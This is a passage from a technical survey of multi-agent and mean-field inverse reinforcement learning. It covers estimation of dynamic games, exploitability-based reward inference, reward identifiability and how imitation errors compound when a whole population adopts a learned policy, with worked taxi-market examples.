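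The first step is the weak point, because the records may contain few observations of each state. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, point out that two-step estimates can be seriously biased in small samples. To make the result depend less on the noisy first step, they propose repeating the estimation. After estimating the parameters, the researcher computes each player's best response to the current estimates of the others' policies. The researcher then replaces the old policy estimates with these responses and estimates the parameters again, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing.

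### When iteration leads to the wrong parameters

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games: A Comment*, constructed a simple game in which this iteration fails. In every period, two firms decide at the same time whether to be active. A firm's gain from being active is a random amount that only it knows, plus θ if the other firm is active too. The true θ is −2, so competition is costly. The random amount is very nearly uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the probabilities of being active

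P₁ = 1 + θP₂ and P₂ = 1 + θP₁.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm is active one third of the time. The two-step method works well here, since 1/3 = 1 + θ/3 gives θ = −2.

Now suppose that the recorded frequencies are 0.33 and 0.34 because of sampling error. The first estimate of θ is −1.98. The update then computes each firm's response to the other. Firm 1 faces a slightly more active rival, so its probability falls to 0.325, while firm 2's rises to 0.345. The gap between them has doubled, and it roughly doubles again in each of the next few rounds. The successive estimates of θ are

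−1.98, −1.98, −1.97, −1.92, −1.78, −1.51, −1.25, −1.10, …

and they settle at −1. The final policies have one firm active 21 per cent of the time and the other 79 per cent.

More data doesn't help, because any difference between the two recorded frequencies, however small, grows in the same way. The limit is −1 for every true θ between −1 and −10. Starting from different policies doesn't reveal the problem either, because the iteration ends at −1 whichever firm starts out more active. In this example, a researcher could still notice that the fitted model predicts 21 and 79 per cent when the data show 33 and 34.

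The cause is the same instability that kept the taxi drivers switching zones under repeated adjustment. Each firm's best response changes twice as much as the other firm's policy does, so errors grow. When the true θ is between −1 and 0, errors shrink and the iteration finds the right value. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler report that the iteration also failed in a simulated model of firms entering a market, where it went to the wrong value in three of five equilibria.

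Aguirregabiria and Mira define their estimator as the stopping point with the highest pseudolikelihood, which gives the right answer with enough data. But the iteration can't reach an unstable stopping point, and finding all the stopping points by other means takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019) changes the update to account for all players' behaviour together, rather than each player's response to the others separately.

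### Making deviations unprofitable

A different approach looks for rewards under which no player could gain much by abandoning the observed behaviour. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, choose θ to minimise the exploitability of the observed policies π^E:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over πᵢ of [ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ^E; θ) − uᵢ(π^E; θ) ].

Here uᵢ is player i's expected total reward, and exploitability is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by changing only their own policy. It is zero exactly when the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium.

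Suppose each of the two drivers independently chooses A 80 per cent of the time. Against this policy, A pays a driver 0.6θ on average and B pays 0.9. At θ = 2, A pays 0.3 more, so a driver would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 by always choosing A, and exploitability, summed over both drivers, is 0.12. At θ = 1, B pays 0.3 more, and exploitability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. Exploitability is zero at θ = 1.5, where both zones pay the same.

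To update θ, the researcher finds each player's best deviation, then differentiates the gain with respect to θ while holding that deviation fixed. For a linear reward, this derivative is the deviation's feature totals minus the observed totals. The other players keep their observed policies, so the calculation doesn't need to differentiate the equilibrium. MFIRL uses a similar idea for populations.

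If each player's gain from any deviation is convex in θ, as it is for linear rewards, then exploitability is convex too, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Goktas and colleagues alternate between small changes to θ that reduce exploitability and small improvements to the deviations. They prove that for Markov games the number of steps needed to reach error ε is at most proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. This bound is polynomial, but halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand. The proof also requires a simulator that supplies derivatives.

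Inferred rewards can be wrong even when exploitability is low. A reward of zero fits any behaviour, as it does for a single agent who optimises perfectly. Goktas and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem when they tested the method on 500 games of each of several economic types, all with known parameters. In markets where buyers have linear preferences, the method recovered the buyers' budgets every time when these were the only unknowns. When it also had to infer preferences, it recovered the true parameters in only 12 per cent of games, although average exploitability was 0.012. In a model of two firms that choose how much to produce, it recovered the true parameters in 95.2 per cent of games.

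These guarantees assume that the researcher knows the observed policies exactly. When only sample records are available, Goktas and colleagues search simultaneously for the parameters and for an equilibrium that reproduces the records. The problem is then no longer convex, and they prove only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. They applied this version to hourly electricity prices in Spain, where its mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. However, they describe fitting both models on data up to December 2018 and testing them on data from January 2018 onward, so the training data included the first year of test data.

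### Continuous actions and crowds

Cars and pedestrians choose accelerations and directions from a continuous range, so a method can't list their actions. Mehr and colleagues use an equilibrium in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with its expected cost over the other players' possible actions. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, every policy is a normal distribution, and one backward pass gives its mean and variance. They handle other games by repeatedly approximating them with games of this form.

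To infer the players' costs, the method updates one player at a time by the difference in feature totals and recomputes the equilibrium after each update. Like Oda's taxi method, it simplifies the update by ignoring how the other players react to a change in one player's cost. On 87 recorded motorway merges in China, it predicted the cars' positions more accurately than a method that treats other cars as moving obstacles, and about as well as an established model of human driving. Learning time rises steeply with the number of players, from about 2 hours for two agents to 26 hours for three in a simulated collision-avoidance task.

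Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, also average over the other players' actions, but they learn the averaged Q values directly from demonstrations, using an existing single-agent method. They tested this in a grid game where two agents collect gems, some of which they can pick up only together. The learned agents each earned 13.05, compared with 14.42 for the experts and 2.04 for MA-AIRL. Agents that just copied the experts' actions earned roughly 4.5, more than MA-AIRL, so MA-AIRL's low score may reflect how hard it is to train more than its model of equilibrium.

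For pedestrians, even the dynamics are unknown. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, adapt the method of Mehr and colleagues by assuming that people walk at constant velocity. This can make the calculated variance of a policy invalid, so they add variance until it is valid, which makes the modelled pedestrians more random than the fitted costs imply. At a busy campus crossing, the method's average position error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.40 for single-agent maximum-entropy IRL, and its error at the end of the path was 0.60 metres, compared with 0.80.

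These are reductions of 35 and 25 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes a more than twofold improvement. The test is also weaker than one would expect from 500 examples, because Chandra and colleagues built them by combining 20 recorded paths in groups of three. Some of the pedestrians in a group may never have met, and the same path can appear in both the training and the test data.

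## Which rewards the demonstrations can identify

A method can reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly and still infer the wrong reward. This matters when someone uses that reward to predict behaviour under new rules. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on the policy in force, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

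### Shaping with a potential that depends on the crowd

In a fixed environment, behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a state-dependent potential, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result. Chen and colleagues extend shaping to mean-field games by letting the potential depend on the population as well. With a discount factor added, the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is

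r(s, a, μₜ) + γΦ(s′, μₜ₊₁) − Φ(s, μₜ).

This leaves both hard and soft equilibria unchanged because a single agent can't influence the population. For any given sequence of distributions, Φ(s, μₜ) depends only on the state and the time. The potentials cancel along a trajectory as before, so the best response to that sequence stays the same. The forward equation doesn't contain the reward, so shaping doesn't affect population consistency either.

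For example, let Φ(s, μ) = −μ(s) and γ = 1. Each move then subtracts the share of drivers in the new zone from the driver's reward and adds the share in the old one. These changes have no effect on behaviour, provided that the last amount subtracted is added back when the shift ends, though an observer might read them as a dislike of crowds.

That final refund is necessary. Chen and colleagues study games with a last step, but their theorem omits the condition that the potential must be the same in every state at that step. Without this condition, a potential of 10 on zone A would give drivers an extra reward of 10 for ending the shift there.

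The theorem also has a converse, that any other kind of added term changes the equilibria of some game, but the proof gives only one example. It subtracts 1 from the reward for moving left in the left-right game and calculates that the share of agents going left falls from 50 to 25 per cent. But 25 per cent is the share a planner would choose, and in equilibrium nobody goes left. The example still works, because the equilibrium does change.

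### One equilibrium shows one crowd

Demonstrations from one equilibrium show how agents respond to only one population distribution, or to one sequence of distributions if the population changes over time. This leaves the reward much more ambiguous than shaping does. If the population has settled, the single-agent result of Cao and colleagues applies at the observed distribution and leaves one free number per state in the reward. At every other distribution, the reward can take any value, and the observed policy and population will still form an equilibrium.

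Suppose the drivers in the two-zone market may also dislike crowding in zone A, and lose δx there when a share x of drivers choose it. The gain from choosing A is then

θ(1 − x/2) − δx − (1 + x)/2.

At the observed share of 0.634, this gain must equal the log-odds of choosing A, 0.549. That leaves one equation for two unknowns:

0.683 · θ − 0.634 · δ = 1.366.

A fare of 2 with no dislike of crowding and a fare of 2.93 with δ = 1 both fit the demonstrations. Recording more shifts in the same market would only make the estimate of the 0.634 share more precise.

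The two rewards make different predictions when conditions change. If the fare in B rises from 1 to 2, the first predicts that 50 per cent of drivers will choose A, and the second predicts about 53 per cent. A researcher who observes the market after the change and finds a share of 0.50 has a second equation,

0.75 · θ − 0.5 · δ = 1.5,

and the only solution to both is θ = 2 and δ = 0.

This takes a lot of data, even though the fare in B has doubled. With 1,000 recorded choices before the change and 1,000 after it, the standard error of δ is about 0.69, which is too large to distinguish δ = 0 from δ = 1 reliably. The standard error of θ is 0.56. When the researcher knows that δ is zero, the first 1,000 choices alone give a standard error of 0.13 for θ.

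A flexible reward model has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The neural network in MF-AIRL takes the population distribution as an input but trains on only one sequence of distributions, so its output for any other distribution is an extrapolation, as in the transfer test described earlier.

### Rewards consistent with a Nash equilibrium

In games with a few players, the other players' observed policies replace the observed crowd. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs, so this condition does not constrain rewards that a player would receive only if the others behaved differently.

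Their main example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag, an observer learns that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other continues, but learns nothing about what either would earn if the other hunted hare. An earlier version of the paper by Freihaut and Ramponi gives two rewards that fit this observation. The table compares them with a typical stag hunt, counting only equilibria in which neither player randomises.

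| Reward | Both hunt stag | One hunts each | Both hunt hare | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical stag hunt | 4 each | stag 0, hare 3 | 3 each | both stag; both hare |
| First feasible reward | 2 each | 0 each | −1 each | both stag |
| Second feasible reward | 2 each | stag −1, hare 2 | −10 each | both stag; one of each |

The first feasible reward removes an equilibrium, and the second adds one in which a lone hunter waits for a stag. Under the true reward, that hunter would do better to switch to hare. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in some games, when players follow an equilibrium of a feasible reward, one of them can gain on the order of 1/(1 − γ) under the true reward by changing strategy. With bounded rewards, this is the largest possible gain, up to a constant factor. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,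 had already pointed out the limits of learning from a single equilibrium.

### What entropy adds

A Nash equilibrium provides only inequalities: the chosen action is at least as good as the others. In a soft equilibrium every action has positive probability, and the probabilities show how much better one action is than another. For two players with an entropy weight of 1, where the second player's policy is ν, Freihaut and Ramponi derive

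Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P^ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This is the single-agent formula of Cao and colleagues, with the reward and the transition probabilities averaged over the other player's actions. In simulations of simple games, rewards recovered from soft equilibria created no new equilibria in which players choose one action with certainty. They also correlated more closely with the true rewards than rewards recovered from Nash equilibria did.

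The equation still identifies only an average reward. In the market with two drivers, the true reward for a driver in A is 2 when alone and 1 on average when the other driver is there too. The other driver is in A 63.4 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.634 × 1 + 0.366 × 2 = 1.366. A reward of 1.366 in both cases fits equally well, although it implies that a driver in A doesn't care whether the other is there. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) finds that even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a soft equilibrium determines the reward uniquely only if the equilibrium satisfies a rank condition.

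Freihaut and Ramponi also value entropy because it makes the equilibrium unique, but as in mean-field games, this holds only when the entropy weight is large enough. For example, two players who each earn 3 for choosing the same zone still have three soft equilibria at an entropy weight of 1.

For soft equilibria, the paper bounds the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is on the order of

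γ² R² · n · k₁k₂ / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴ ).

R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of states, and k₁ and k₂ are the two players' numbers of actions. ε is the exploitability the researcher will accept in the game with entropy, and Δ is the smallest probability either player gives any action. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4, and halving Δ multiplies it by 16. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000.

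The factor Δ⁴ means that the researcher needs more data when the expert rarely makes mistakes, because the logarithms of very small probabilities have to be estimated. The earlier version's bound for Nash equilibria does not have this factor. With more players, k₁k₂ becomes the product of all players' action counts, which is nearly 10 million for ten players with five actions each. The result also assumes a simulator that can sample any combination of actions in any state.

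Even a researcher who meets this bound can only estimate a set of rewards accurately, and can't tell from the data which of them is the true one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* gives the first worst-case optimal rates for estimating such sets, for both exact and approximate equilibria.

### Two environments for a single agent

Data from a different environment can resolve these ambiguities, but more data of the same kind can't. Cao and colleagues prove this for a single agent with an entropy bonus. Observing one policy isn't enough to separate the immediate reward from the value of future states, because both raise an action's probability in the same way.

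Suppose driving to the airport instead of staying in town earns a driver d more now and c more in the next and last period. The log-odds of choosing the airport are d + γc, where γ is the driver's discount factor. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the airport 80.2 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1.4). Another driver with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 chooses it 73.1 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1.0). The log-odds differ by 0.4, which must equal (0.9 − 0.5)c, so c = 1 and d = 0.5.

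In general, let the two environments have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities P and P̃. Two rewards can both fit the behaviour in both environments only if their difference is a shaping term in each:

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Constant functions w and w̃ always solve these equations. If there are no other solutions, the reward is identified up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. With n states and k actions there are nk equations in 2n unknowns, so two actions can be enough if they have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can greatly distort the recovered reward if non-constant functions nearly solve the equations.

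### Can a change in the population serve as a second environment?

When the number of vacant taxis in a district changes, each driver's transition probabilities change too, and the drivers' new choices provide a second set of equations. But Cao and colleagues' result also requires the reward to stay the same, so Freihaut and Ramponi's two-player version requires the average reward to be equal against both of the other player's policies.

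Whether this condition holds depends partly on how the researcher writes the model. If the reward for choosing A includes the expected fare, the reward rises from 1.37 to 1.50 when the share of drivers there falls from 0.634 to 0.50, and the condition fails. If the reward is for having a passenger, and crowding affects only the chance of getting one, the reward stays the same. Oda's taxi model has this second form. If drivers disliked crowding itself, the condition would fail in either case.

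If the reward can depend arbitrarily on the population distribution, observing more equilibria never identifies it. Each new distribution adds nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities. The researcher has to assume some link between the rewards at different distributions, such as the term δx.

With such an assumption, multiple equilibria help identify the rewards. When an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, the gain from choosing A is k(x − ½) + b. Suppose 7 per cent of drivers choose A in one city (x = 0.07). They may be following the crowd (k = 6, b = 0), or they may ignore it and find A unattractive (k = 0, b = −2.58). If 93 per cent choose A in a second city with the same rewards (x = 0.93), only the first explanation fits both cities.

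Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, deliberately place the same agents in different groups. New partners follow different policies, which changes the transition probabilities each agent faces. Each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus a weight λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group. Demonstrations from one group identify the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping, even if the researcher knows λ. If every agent appears in two groups and a rank condition holds for each pair of groups, the demonstrations identify all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For a two-player game, three agents observed in all three pairings can be enough. The method assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, and so doesn't change with its partners.

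When the reward does depend on what others do, a researcher needs variation in both the transition law and the other agents' policies to identify it. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study a firm whose profit may depend in any way on the state, its own action and its rival's action. A change in the transition law helps to separate current profit from future value, and a change in the rival's policy helps to separate the profits earned against each of the rival's actions. With two states and two actions for each firm, there are eight unknown profits, and identifying them up to a constant takes at least three different rival policies and two transition laws.

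These policies can satisfy the rank condition even when they are almost identical, but they then provide very little information. If B's fare in the driver example had risen only to 1.10, the share in A would have fallen from 0.634 to 0.620. The two equations would still have a unique solution, but estimating δ as precisely as before would take about 80 times as many records. Liu and Lin prove more generally that when a rival's policy varies a tenth as much, measuring that rival's effect takes roughly 100 times as much data. If two rivals' policies each vary a tenth as much, measuring an effect that depends on both jointly takes roughly 10,000 times as much.

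Liu and Lin looked for usable variation in American Airlines' decisions to serve 241 US routes between 2016 and 2019, dividing the data into six groups by period and distance. Southwest, the rival, was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters. Even for the best-conditioned measure of how Southwest affects American's profit, the 95 per cent confidence interval was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed choices spanned 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information. They also couldn't reject a model in which American's profit doesn't depend on Southwest's action.

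Some of the variation between groups may not be usable either. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing the data, and in three of them Southwest's policy differed between groups no more than sampling noise could explain. Where the policy does differ, the groups may contain different kinds of route, with different profits. The Manhattan bicycle data have a similar problem, because weekday and weekend riders probably want different things.

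## What happens when everyone adopts the learned policy

If a researcher gives a learned policy to one new agent, the population of experts around it stays the same. If everyone adopts the policy, it determines how the whole population behaves, so each agent's errors change the environment for the others.

### One learner or a population of learners

In the two-zone market with a fare of 1.50 in zone A and no entropy bonus, 80 per cent of drivers choose A in equilibrium and both zones pay 0.90. If a learned policy always chooses A, a single driver who uses it among the experts also earns 0.90. If every driver uses it, A pays 0.75 and B pays 1.00, so any one driver would gain 0.25 by switching to B.

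A researcher can infer the fare correctly and still arrive at this policy. If the crowd is held at 80 per cent, both zones pay the same, so always choosing A is a best response and a planning algorithm may return it.

Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, therefore judge a learned policy by what happens when everyone uses it. Let V(π′, μ^π) be the expected total reward of one agent who uses π′ while everyone else uses π. The Nash imitation gap of a learned policy π̂ is

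max over π′ of V(π′, μ^π̂) − V(π̂, μ^π̂).

This is the exploitability of π̂, and it is 0.25 in the example. It is zero exactly when π̂ is an equilibrium policy, though not necessarily the expert's. When agents prefer to be where others are and there is no entropy bonus, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be in A and also for everyone to be in B. A learned policy that sends everyone to B then has zero exploitability even if all the experts were in A.

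### How the gap grows with the horizon

Computing the gap requires knowing the reward, so Ramponi and colleagues instead bound it in terms of how closely the learner matches the expert. They assume the expert is in a hard equilibrium. Let T be the number of time steps and R the largest absolute value of the reward. Let K bound how strongly the transition probabilities react to the crowd, and L how strongly the reward does. The error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's probabilities, at the time step where that sum is largest.

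| Do transitions depend on the crowd? | What the method compares | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No | Actions, in the states experts visit | T²(2L + R) · ε |
| No | State-action frequencies | T(2L + R) · ε |
| Yes | Actions, in the states experts visit | [ 2(L + R)(1 + K)ᵀ/K² + RT² ] · ε |
| Yes | Frequencies of one learner among experts | [ 2(L + R)(1 + K)ᵀ/K + RT ] · ε |
| Yes | Frequencies of a population of learners | [ 3KRT² + (2L + R)T ] · ε |

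When transitions do not depend on the crowd, copying actions gives a quadratic bound because a wrong action can leave an agent in the wrong state for the rest of the horizon. After t steps, the learner's state distribution can differ from the expert's by tε, and adding these differences over T steps gives a total of order T². A method that matches frequencies limits the difference to ε at every step, so the total is of order T. These are the usual single-agent rates, and a reward that depends on the crowd adds only the term in L.

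When transitions depend on the crowd, errors compound. Let dₜ be the difference between the learners' population distribution and the experts'. Ramponi and colleagues show that copying actions gives

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + K) · dₜ + ε.

At each step, the existing difference carries over and new mistakes add ε. The altered population also changes everyone's transitions, which adds at most K times the existing difference. Repeating this for T steps produces the factor (1 + K)ᵀ.

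Training against the expert population has the same weakness. The plug-in method, for example, compares a single learner with the experts in a population of experts. Once everyone adopts the learned policy, a small difference between the learner and the experts becomes a difference between the new population and the expert one, which then grows in the same way.

The last row of the table doesn't have this growth because its error already measures the difference between the two crowds. If the crowds differ by at most ε at every step, an agent's transition probabilities differ by at most Kε per step. These differences add up over the horizon rather than multiply, which gives the term in KT².

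The bounds use the size of the crowd's effect but not its direction, so the true gap can be far smaller than the bounds in a game where a shift in the crowd tends to correct itself.

### The attractor game

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the compounding with a game that has a good state and a bad one. Everyone starts in the good state, where the reward is 0 per step. In the bad state the reward is −1 per step, and nobody can leave. An agent in the good state can move to the bad one or try to stay. Trying to stay fails with probability K · m, capped at 1, where m is the share of the population already in the bad state. If everyone always tries to stay, m remains zero and nobody enters the bad state, so this is an equilibrium.

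Suppose the learner copies this policy but jumps by mistake with probability α at each step. When everyone uses the learned policy, the share in the bad state follows

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + (1 − mₜ) · [ α + (1 − α) · K · mₜ ].

While m and α are small, their products hardly matter, and the equation is approximately mₜ₊₁ = (1 + K)mₜ + α. Its solution is

mₜ ≈ α · ( (1 + K)ᵗ − 1 ) / K.

With K = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the approximation puts 16.4 per cent of the population in the bad state after 30 steps. The exact equation gives a lower figure, 14.5 per cent, because it accounts for the shrinking number of agents who can still fall in. If the environment did not react, mistakes alone would put 3.0 per cent there.

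Ramponi and colleagues calculated outcomes, without training any imitation algorithm, for a range of mistake rates, with K between 0.01 and 0.5 and horizons of 3 to 100 steps. They divided what they took to be the Nash imitation gap by each measure of error and recorded the largest ratio. As K increased, the ratio grew roughly exponentially with the horizon both for copying actions and for matching frequencies in the expert crowd. It grew much less for matching the frequencies of a whole population of learners.

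The formula for the gap is wrong because it adds up the share of learners in the bad state over time, which would be correct if an agent who never jumped lost nothing. Such an agent can still fall in, because the other learners have filled the bad state. At K = 0.1 and α = 0.001, a learner loses 1.26 over a horizon of 30 steps, and an agent who always tries to stay loses 0.85. The true gap is therefore 0.41, slightly less than the 0.43 it would be with no reaction. The simulation correctly shows the whole population becoming much worse off, but no individual can avoid most of that loss by deviating.

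### Whether the exponential growth is real

Ramponi and colleagues state that no lower bound was known for this setting, so their exponential upper bounds might have been larger than necessary. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the analysis but also proves only upper bounds.

A small change to the attractor game shows that the exponential growth can actually occur. The changed game has a shelter that agents can enter from the good state, and it pays 0 per step regardless of what the crowd does. Always trying to stay is still an equilibrium, because 0 is the most anyone can earn. But if everyone uses the learned policy, an agent can now avoid the whole loss by entering the shelter at the first step. The gap becomes 1.26, and the paper's formula is exact for this version of the game.

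For a small enough mistake rate and a long horizon, the gap is about α(1 + K)ᵀ/K². The error in the learner's actions is 2α, so the bound for copying actions is only about four times the actual gap here. The error of one learner among experts is about 2Tα, which grows only linearly with the horizon, so the gap is still exponentially larger. Without further assumptions about the game, neither method can have a guarantee that is polynomial in the horizon.

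Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove a related lower bound for finite populations. When transitions depend on the population, using the exact mean-field equilibrium in a game with N players and horizon T can leave an exploitability proportional to T unless N is at least of order 2ᵀ, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This error comes from the randomness of a finite population rather than from imitation.

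Games with a few players have lower bounds of a different kind, because one player's deviation can take the others into states the experts never visited. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, construct a game with three states in which one player decides whether to enter a contest. In equilibrium that player never enters, so the demonstrations don't show how the opponent should play the contest. A player facing the learned policy can enter and exploit it. For any method that learns from a fixed data set, some game of this kind leaves an expected gap of at least (T − 1)/60, however many demonstrations there are.

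*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses another game to show that the problem remains even when the transition probabilities are known. It helps to ask the experts what they would do in states they don't normally reach. The later paper's algorithm does this and reaches a gap of ε with on the order of 1/ε² answers.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that copying actions is enough when each expert's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. The gap is then at most of order nε/(1 − γ)² for n players and discount factor γ.

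States the experts never visit are harmless in a mean-field game, because one agent's deviation doesn't affect anyone else. If the learner exactly matches the experts' actions in every state they do visit, it produces the same population distribution and the gap is zero, but small errors can grow into large ones.

### Training against the learner's own crowd

To avoid the exponential bound, Ramponi and colleagues propose comparing the experts with a whole population of learners during training. The learner solves

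min over π of max over f of [ V_f(π^E, μ^E) − V_f(π, μ^π) ].

Here f is a function of state, action and time with values between −1 and 1, and V_f is the expected total reward when f is the reward function. The function f plays the same role as the candidate reward in MF-AIRL, but changing π now also changes the crowd, which MF-AIRL holds fixed at μ^E. Maximising V_f(π, μ^π) is therefore a planner's problem, known as mean-field control.

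The proposal doesn't improve the guarantee for an already learned policy. The table shows the three bounds for the same policy in the attractor game, with K = 0.1, α = 0.001 and a horizon of 30 steps.

| What the method compares | Error ε | Multiplier | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.002 | 4,390 | 8.8 |
| Frequencies of one learner among experts | 0.059 | 379 | 22 |
| Frequencies of a population of learners | 0.267 | 300 | 80 |

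The largest possible gap in this game is 29, so the last bound does not constrain this policy's gap. That bound has the smallest multiplier, but its error already includes the growth that appears in the multipliers of the other two bounds.

The advantage comes from reducing that error in training. For a horizon of 100 steps, guaranteeing a gap below 1 requires an error in the actions below 0.0000004, which no realistic data set could confirm. The error between the two crowds only has to be below 0.0003. That is still demanding, but the learner can observe the drift directly in a simulator of the whole population and correct it.

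Ramponi and colleagues leave a working algorithm to future research. One unresolved point is whether the minimum and the maximum can be swapped, as solving for the best π under each f requires. The standard justification requires the set of frequencies that policies can produce to be convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. The set is convex when transitions are fixed, but may not be when they depend on the crowd. In the market with strong crowding, sending everyone to A gives 0.20 pick-ups there per driver, and sending nobody gives none. Averaging these outcomes puts half the drivers in A with 0.10 pick-ups per driver, but actually sending half the drivers there gives 0.30.

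Even if the method works, it imitates the experts without recovering their reward. Once the learner's frequencies match the expert's, the objective is zero for every f, so it can't identify the true reward. Before then, f is the reward for which a planner would move the population towards the observed behaviour, whereas the experts respond to their own individual rewards. Also, f can't depend on the population, although the true reward may. Ramponi and colleagues note that recovering the reward may require a different approach.

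### Shocks that hit the whole population

So far, the crowd's path has been predictable once everyone's policy is known. But a storm or sudden news can move the whole population at once, and averaging over many agents doesn't remove this randomness, which is called common noise in mean-field games. Agents then have to take the crowd's current distribution μ into account, so their policy becomes π(a | s, μ).

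Lambrecht and Laurière distinguish the same two uses of a learned policy. For one learner among experts, the loss from copying actions is at most RT²ε, whether or not the rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the crowd. For a whole population of learners, the bound again grows exponentially, with 1 + K + G in place of 1 + K, where G bounds how strongly policies react to the crowd. An error in the crowd now also changes what everyone does, so the bound can grow exponentially even when the crowd has no effect on transitions. If the method instead matches the frequencies of the two populations, the bound is quadratic in the horizon. These results cover only deviations to policies whose reaction to the crowd is also bounded by G.

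They tested the importance of observing the crowd in three simulated games:

- Two options: agents prefer the less crowded option, and shocks sometimes override their choices.
- Beach bar: agents on a ring of 20 places want to be near a bar but avoid crowds, and shocks move everyone at a given place together.
- Night clubs: agents want to be near one of two clubs and near each other, and shocks move neighbouring groups.

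For each game, the experiments covered a grid of 25 combinations of two parameters, with five runs per combination. They compared a learner that observed the population distribution with one that knew only its own state and the time. The learner that observed the distribution performed better throughout, though its advantage in reward among experts was less clear in the night-club game.

The second learner fails because it can only reproduce the experts' average behaviour. Suppose experts choose zone A 80 per cent of the time when it is empty and 20 per cent when it is crowded, and both situations are equally common. A learner that can't observe the crowd chooses A half the time in both situations. The better learner needs up-to-date information about the whole population whenever it acts, which a real driver or trader may not have.

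*Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning* (2024) studies a related situation in which an outside signal, such as public route recommendations, influences the behaviour of the whole population.

### Predicting the effect of a higher fare

Imitating a policy is not enough to predict behaviour when the rules change. In the original two-zone market, 63.4 per cent of drivers choose A when the fare there is 2, and a copied policy predicts the same share at any other fare. A researcher who has recovered the reward can change the fare in the model, but must then compute a new equilibrium to predict the new share.

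Suppose the fare in A rises to 3. If the crowd stays frozen at 0.634, a driver in A still finds a passenger with probability 0.683, and the predicted share is

σ(3 × 0.683 − 0.817) ≈ 0.774.

But if 77.4 per cent of drivers went to A, the chance of a passenger there would fall to 0.613, and some of them would do better in B. The new equilibrium solves

x = σ(2.5 − 2x),

which gives x ≈ 0.736. The frozen crowd overstates the increase in A's share by 37 per cent.

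The frozen prediction could be right for the first evening, if drivers still expect the old crowd. If they then respond each evening to the previous evening's crowd, the share goes from 0.774 to 0.722, then 0.742, then 0.734, and settles at 0.736.

The Nash imitation gap would not reveal this forecasting error. If everyone used the policy computed for the frozen crowd, a driver could gain only 0.007 by deviating, including the entropy bonus. Drivers lose little when the split is slightly wrong, but a planner would still get the wrong forecast of how many taxis will be in each zone.

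If we hold the crowd fixed when crowding is stronger, we can even predict the wrong direction of change. In the earlier market where raising an already high fare reduces pick-ups in zone A, we would predict an increase.

Computing a new equilibrium corrects for the drivers' reactions, but not for a wrong reward. The original data also fitted drivers who dislike crowding in A and receive a fare of 2.93 there. If their fare rises by 1, the new equilibrium has 71.9 per cent of them in A, instead of the 73.6 per cent predicted from the other reward.
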